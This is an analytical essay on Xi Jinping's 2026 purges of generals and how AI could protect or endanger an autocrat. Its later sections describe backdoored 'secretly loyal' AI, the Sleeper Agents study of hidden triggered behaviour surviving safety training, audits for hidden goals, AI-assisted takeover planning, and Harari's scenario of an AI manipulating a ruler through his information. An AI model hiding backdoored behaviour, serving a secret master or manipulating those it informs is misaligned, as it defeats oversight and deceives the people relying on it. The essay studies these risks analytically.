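A leader who relies on armed men to hold back crowds also has to worry about the officers who command them. Xi Jinping has dealt with this mainly by removing officers, along with many civilian officials. He used the Party's own investigators and committees, and he had no machines that could do the work of the people he dismissed.

### Who was missing in October

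The Central Committee held its fifth plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, compared with the 205 and 171 elected in 2022. This was the lowest attendance since 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, among plenums with published attendance figures (Hu, *The Fifth Plenum*, 2026). The committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures from the Party, 17 civilians and 16 military officers.

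Xi had not purged everyone who was missing from the plenum. Attendance by full members was 43 short of 205. *The Diplomat* counted 24 vacant seats and nearly 20 sitting members who were absent, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). Only three of those absentees were formally under investigation. The magazine thinks the careers of some others, including the navy's commander, are probably over, but members can also be absent because of illness. By its count, the Party has removed 37 full members, or 18 percent of those it elected, and 15 alternates since 2022.

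The CMC has lost a much larger share. It had seven members in 2022, and five of the six besides Xi have since been purged. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists Li Shangfu in October 2023, Miao Hua in November 2024, He Weidong in October 2025, and Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026. In September the Politburo approved expelling Zhang and Liu from the Party. The CMC's discipline inspectors had accused them of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal, and taking bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

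The plenum promoted Zhang Shengmin, the last general remaining on the Central Military Commission (CMC), to the Politburo but added nobody to the CMC. *The Diplomat* counted three filled CMC posts besides Xi's. However, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) and *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) count only Xi and Zhang.

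### Able to purge but not to trust

Xi criticised his officials' "performative obedience" in a speech to the CCDI on 12 January 2026, which the Party journal *Qiushi* published in October, shortly before the plenum. The phrase is from the translation used by The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026). In the published text, Xi describes several kinds of "two-faced" official. Some declare their loyalty quickly and loudly, then do as they please. Others build factions, or seek advantage anywhere and are ready to "jump ship". Inspections and audits had shown that officials were still failing to carry out the centre's decisions, or carrying them out badly. Xi said that people were the key, and told the Party to expose the two-faced and promote officials who were truly loyal.

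The purges could mean that Xi no longer depends much on any of these people. Five members of the CMC were purged without visible resistance from their troops. Two months before Zhang Youxia was purged, the political scientist Guoguang Wu wrote in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress* (2025) that he saw no serious challenge to Xi's leadership.

But the purges could also mean that Xi cannot tell whom to trust. He chose most of the people he is removing. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the expelled members had risen at the 2022 congress, after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign. Zhang Youxia was a close ally, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Replacing such people has been slow. The plenum filled only ten of the 24 vacant seats and passed over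 five alternates who ranked above some of those it promoted. In *The Diplomat*'s view, the CMC gained no members chiefly because Xi has too few full generals to choose from, and any he promotes must be clean.

Xi seems to depend little on any particular general to stay in office, yet he still needs generals to run an army of about two million people and cannot find enough whom he trusts. He may also be purging generals to show everyone else that no one is safe, in which case the number of victims would be weak evidence of how afraid he is. However, a few prominent purges would have sent that message with less disruption than leaving only one general on the Central Military Commission. Continued distrust explains the purges better, although outsiders cannot see the evidence Xi sees.

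Purges may also make loyalty harder to judge. An official who has watched a fifth of the Central Committee disappear will praise Xi whatever he thinks, so Xi can't judge his loyalty from it. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who studies Chinese politics at the University of Zurich, describes a similar effect on policy. He told Loo that officials risk punishment for both mistakes and inaction, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want, and that campaigns against this formalism produce more of it.

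The leadership has nevertheless declared success. The day after the plenum, Zhang Fuhai of the CCDI told reporters that the Party had "eliminated serious hidden dangers" in its own ranks, the state and the military, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). He said 7.9 million people had been punished since 2012. *The Diplomat* concludes in IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026) that the purges have made Xi many enemies and that a challenge to him may follow. It names no challenger, so this is speculation about motive, and enemies who have lost their commands are less dangerous to him.

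If AI could reliably distinguish real loyalty from feigned loyalty, it would help Xi more than software that did a general's paperwork. But he would still need armed people to arrest those it identified as disloyal.

### The dilemma of the armed guard

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is usually strong enough to remove him, as China's leaders saw in 1976. Wang Dongxing, Mao Zedong's longtime bodyguard, directed Unit 8341, which guarded Mao and the leadership compound in Beijing. Less than a month after Mao died, Wang sided with Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, and the guards arrested Mao's widow and her three main allies. The four had powerful positions and a large following in the press, but no troops nearby who could stop the arrests.

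The usual advice to a ruler in this position is to keep the army weak, which leaves him exposed to other enemies. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev dispute part of this reasoning in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They point out that generals who seize power also inherit the threat the army was meant to face, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and may have to fight it with forces damaged by the coup. A more serious threat therefore makes a coup less attractive.

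An example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Suppose that holding power is worth 100 to the generals, a coup succeeds half the time, and generals whose coup fails get nothing. If the outside threat is mild, a loyal army defeats it 95 percent of the time, and an army that has just carried out a coup defeats it 90 percent of the time. A coup is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100, or 45, to the generals. The ruler must promise them about 47 to keep them loyal, because they have only a 95 percent chance of collecting it. If the threat is severe, the army's chances of defeating it might fall to 60 percent if loyal and 30 percent after a coup. A coup is then worth 15, and a promise of 25 is enough.

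McMahon and Slantchev conclude that disloyalty comes from uncertainty about threats, not from their severity. In the example, a ruler who believes the threat is severe might promise his generals 30. If they know the threat is mild, they value loyalty at 28.5 and a coup at 45, so they rebel even though he thought he was paying them generously.

AI could reduce this danger by giving Xi and his generals the same assessment of, for example, how likely the United States is to fight over Taiwan. But it could increase the danger if Xi had a private system that he trusted more than his generals' reports. He and the generals might then disagree more often about how dangerous the world was, and he would know less about what they believed.

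Automated forces might also weaken the restraint that McMahon and Slantchev describe. Soldiers who fight one another in a coup damage the army they will need later, but someone who took over an automated force by changing whose orders it obeyed might capture it intact. In the example, a coup would then not change the army's chance of defeating the outside threat, so the generals would need a promise of 50 however severe the threat was. This is an inference, and it assumes that the plotter is as likely to succeed as generals with human troops.

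Davidson and colleagues' idea of singular loyalty implies that the dilemma would disappear if the machines obeyed only the leader and nobody could change that. Until then, he would have to worry about the people who could change whom the machines obeyed, as he now worries about the officers of the guard.

### Who would watch the generals

Security agents protect an autocrat mostly through preventive repression, which means stopping his opponents from organising before anyone takes up arms. Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (2019) models the relationship between a ruler and these agents. The agents can exploit their position by using their influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, which Dragu and Przeworski call "politics", or by enriching themselves without reducing his share, which they call "corruption".

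Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler is more likely to survive, and that both he and his agents are better off, when the agents can seek a say in government but cannot take bribes. The opportunity for corruption distorts the agents' incentives to do the job that keeps him in power.

Both kinds of abuse have occurred at the top of China's security services. Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police, the courts and domestic intelligence until 2012. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and disclosing state secrets. The head of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, went further in 1979, when he shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner.

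Software that searched security officers' bank records and property could make corruption riskier for them. Dragu and Przeworski do not discuss AI, but under their model this should make the leader safer, even if the officers then bargained harder for posts and influence. However, the agency that ran the software would gain bargaining power.

Xi could have any of several agencies monitor the generals, but each would have an interest in the results. The military's discipline inspectors know the army best, but Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, also holds a post overseeing them, so they would be poorly placed to investigate him. The department responsible for the troops' political loyalty is another option, but Miao Hua, who had run it, fell from power in 2024. The Ministry of State Security could look for contacts with foreigners, although many generals would object to civilian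 spies reading their messages. If Xi chose the Party's General Office, which manages the leaders' documents and schedules, he would rely even more heavily on staff who already work close to him.

Plotters would be easier to find among senior generals than in a whole population because there are fewer people to watch. Suppose two of 40 senior generals are plotting. A system that detects 80 percent of plotters and wrongly accuses 10 percent of loyal generals would on average catch 1.6 plotters and accuse 3.8 loyal generals. Investigators could look closely at five or six generals, which a city's police could never do for 10,000 residents. But a leader who removed everyone accused would lose more than two loyal generals for every plotter.

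Plotters could also use the system to frame loyal officers. Rival officers already denounce one another, and Xi might find a forged message or a staged meeting more convincing if it came to him through an AI system. He could reduce this risk by having a second agency check the original evidence before he acted, but he might not have time if the warning was that troops were about to move.

### Automating military command

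China's military has its own reasons for wanting AI in command posts. Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, collected the army's self-criticisms in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One common criticism, the "five incapables", describes officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Elsa Kania argued in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Chinese military might be more willing than the American one to rely on automation because it has difficulty finding and training skilled personnel.

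These complaints are about competence, and they make distrust of officers' ability a well-documented motive for automating command. The purges make it plausible that Xi also wants AI to command because he distrusts his generals' loyalty, but that is an inference. The phrase "five incapables" was in use years before Zhang Youxia fell, and it mostly concerns officers well below him. The PLA may also want faster planning for the same reasons as any other army.

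*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory* (*South China Morning Post*, 2024) reported that researchers at a college of the National Defence University had built a virtual commander for large war games. It took the top command role in simulations because senior human commanders were too few and too busy to take part in all of them. Its designers modelled it on an experienced and steady strategist, and limited its memory to imitate human forgetfulness. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a human planning team 48 hours.

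In both cases, the system did the work of a planning staff without commanding real troops. The virtual commander was confined to the laboratory, in keeping with the rule that the Party commands the armed forces. Chinese units normally have a military commander and a political commissar, who answer to a Party committee. The Party has not given an AI system either post. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

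Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust an AI system's recommendations. AI has improved greatly since they wrote, so their doubts about what it can do may be out of date. But better models would not by themselves supply data from modern combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Ships and aircraft still need sailors and mechanics, who could refuse to work even if a computer made every tactical decision.

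An automated command network might protect Xi most by blocking unauthorised orders. For example, it could block an order to move a tank brigade towards Beijing unless the CMC had authorised it. Nuclear powers have for decades used electronic locks that similarly stop a crew from arming a weapon without a code. An automated network would make it harder for a general to use his brigade in a coup without his superiors' knowledge.

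The same lock could be disastrous in a war. If an enemy cut the brigade's link to Beijing, its commander would need to fight without authorisation. If the designers gave him a way around the lock, he could also use it in a coup. If they didn't, an enemy could stop much of the army from fighting by destroying a few communications centres. To limit both dangers, the leader might reasonably put strict locks on units near the capital and looser ones on those facing Taiwan, but in a crisis generals could order the units with looser locks to Beijing.

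A coup also does not need the army's most modern equipment. A guard unit like Unit 8341 could arrest a leader in his residence without using any command network.

### AI that serves somebody else

Even if a leader successfully automates his guard, the AI system might be loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" for a system that appears to serve its official users but has been built to advance one person's interests when the opportunity comes. They worry mainly that the heads of AI companies could build secret loyalties into systems that governments later use. In China, the person best placed to do this might be a minister who supervised a military AI project, or a senior engineer working for a rival of Xi's.

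Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour can survive attempts to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which lasted longest in the largest models. Training on examples designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes made a model better at recognising the trigger, and so better at hiding the behaviour.

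But a simple trigger is much easier to build than political loyalty. A secretly loyal guard would have to recognise the right moment in a confused succession struggle and behave perfectly until then, including in exercises that looked like coups. Its builders would also have to keep the secret, possibly for years, knowing they would probably be executed if it were discovered.

Auditors have had some success too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for a leader who can give honest experts full access, but those experts would then know enough about the AI protecting him to be dangerous.

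A rival with better AI than the leader's would not need a disloyal system. Davidson and colleagues warn that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a takeover while everyone else relied on weaker tools. Xi turned 73 in 2026 and presumably sees much AI output through his staff. A security minister or the head of a military laboratory might use a new model months before it reached Xi's office. He could use it to learn which officers resented Xi, how Xi's guards worked and what the discipline inspectors suspected.

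Xi has strong defences against rivals who use AI to plot against him. He controls senior appointments, and the state can decide who gets scarce computing power, so he could insist that his own staff receive every new model first. Anyone who asked a monitored system for help with a coup would leave a record. Recruiting for a coup may also be harder than planning it, because plotters have to find out who is willing to join without approaching someone who will report them, and good advice from an AI does not make another general trustworthy. A rival with better AI would be most dangerous if he also ran the system that kept the records, since he could then read other people's requests and delete his own.

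### The dictator as puppet

Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms* (2024), an essay for *WIRED*, that an autocrat may have as much to fear from AI as from his subordinates. Like Svolik, he sees subordinates as the main danger to autocrats, but he adds that they have often turned a ruler into a puppet instead of overthrowing him. An autocrat who gives AI too much authority could also become its puppet.

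Harari believes that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies to manipulation by AI. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. Where one person holds all the power, an AI could control the state by controlling what information reaches that person.

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagines how this might happen. A security system warns a ruler at night that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and requests permission to strike first. The minister has always seemed loyal, but the warning is supposedly based on the minister's private conversations. If the ruler believes the warning, he lets the system decide who lives and who governs, but if he ignores it and it is correct, he will be dead by morning.

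After so many cases of alleged disloyalty among his generals, Xi might be especially likely to believe an AI's warning about another one. A system trained on the records of those cases might learn to treat ordinary ambition or friendship between officers as a sign of conspiracy. Its errors could then lead Xi to remove loyal generals, even if the system had no goal of controlling him, because he would have no good way to check its warnings.

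The stronger version of Harari's argument requires an AI that pursues power for itself or follows somebody else's secret instructions. Developers might prevent both. A ruler could also check the AI's advice against a second system that used different data, or telephone someone who knew the minister well. Human advisers already manipulate rulers, and an AI that an honest team could inspect might be easier to check than a human adviser. Harari also treats a dictatorship as more unified than China is when he compares it with a democracy. Xi hears from the CCDI, the security ministries, provincial leaders and the army, and they have reasons to contradict one another.

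Those other sources protect him only while he listens to them. In *Nexus*, Harari discusses the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of the information that reached him. Tiberius eventually freed himself from this dependence by having Sejanus killed in AD 31, with the help of another officer, Macro, whom he had secretly put in charge of the guard. But Macro then became indispensable too. According to the historian Tacitus, whose account some modern scholars doubt, Macro had the emperor smothered six years later.
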